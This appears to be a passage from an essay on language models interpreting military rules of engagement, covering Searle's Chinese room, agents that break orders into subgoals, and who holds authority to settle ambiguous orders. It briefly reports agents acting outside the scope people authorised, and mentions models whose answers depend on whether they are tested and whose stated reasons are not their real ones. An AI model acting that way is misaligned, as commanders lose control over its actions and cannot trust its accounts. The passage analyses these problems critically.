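The case for language models as interpreters of written rules starts from how people learn meanings. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) reply to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following instructions. The man would not understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Nunes and Antunes answer that understanding depends on the whole system and its connection to the world, not on whether one component understands. They borrow David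 Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument, in which nobody could make a crumbly cake by following a recipe because recipes are only symbols and symbols are not crumbly.

Nunes and Antunes hold that a machine could learn what a symbol means by dealing with a community that uses it and experiencing the situations in which it matters. Language models partly meet this condition, since they learned from an enormous record of people arguing about rules and continue to receive corrections from users and developers. But Nunes and Antunes do not claim that present models have learned meaning this way. Even a model that has read every report on checkpoints has never watched a driver misunderstand a raised palm. Cameras, exercises and regular reviews could supply some of that experience.

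*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, divides an instruction into smaller goals and ranks them as circumstances change. In doing so it reinterprets what the commander meant, and the judgement he exercised in giving the instruction may no longer control the result. Developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Soldiers also turn a general order into smaller tasks, and good armies want them to. But a lieutenant who goes too far can be held to account, whereas an agent can take hundreds of steps before anybody checks what it has done.

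### Objections that a perfect reader would still face

Suppose that developers built a model with none of the faults found in these tests. Its answers would not depend on how a question was worded or whether the model was being tested. The reasons it gave would be its real ones, and it would read an order correctly whenever a correct reading existed. The objections based on instability, shared mistakes and poor results would no longer apply. Much of the case for preferring a sentry's reading would also disappear, because the sentry would have a worse record than the model.

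Fenoglio's objection would remain, since he grants that models may become far more capable. A commander could meet it in practice by taking responsibility for everything the model decided, as he does for weapons. But he would have to know enough about the model's interpretations of the rules to answer for them, and in an unforeseen case he would have no known correct answer to check them against. He would have to judge the model's argument himself or trust its record on other cases.

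Even a perfect model could not settle what an order means if it has no right reading. If the lieutenant's intention did not extend to the driverless truck, an honest model could only report that his words leave the matter open and set out the arguments. If it chose one reading for the whole platoon, it would in effect be issuing a new order, and only a competent authority can issue rules of engagement. A perfectly trained sentry would not have that authority either. His commander could delegate the choice to the sentry or the model, and would have to decide which of them he was prepared to answer for.
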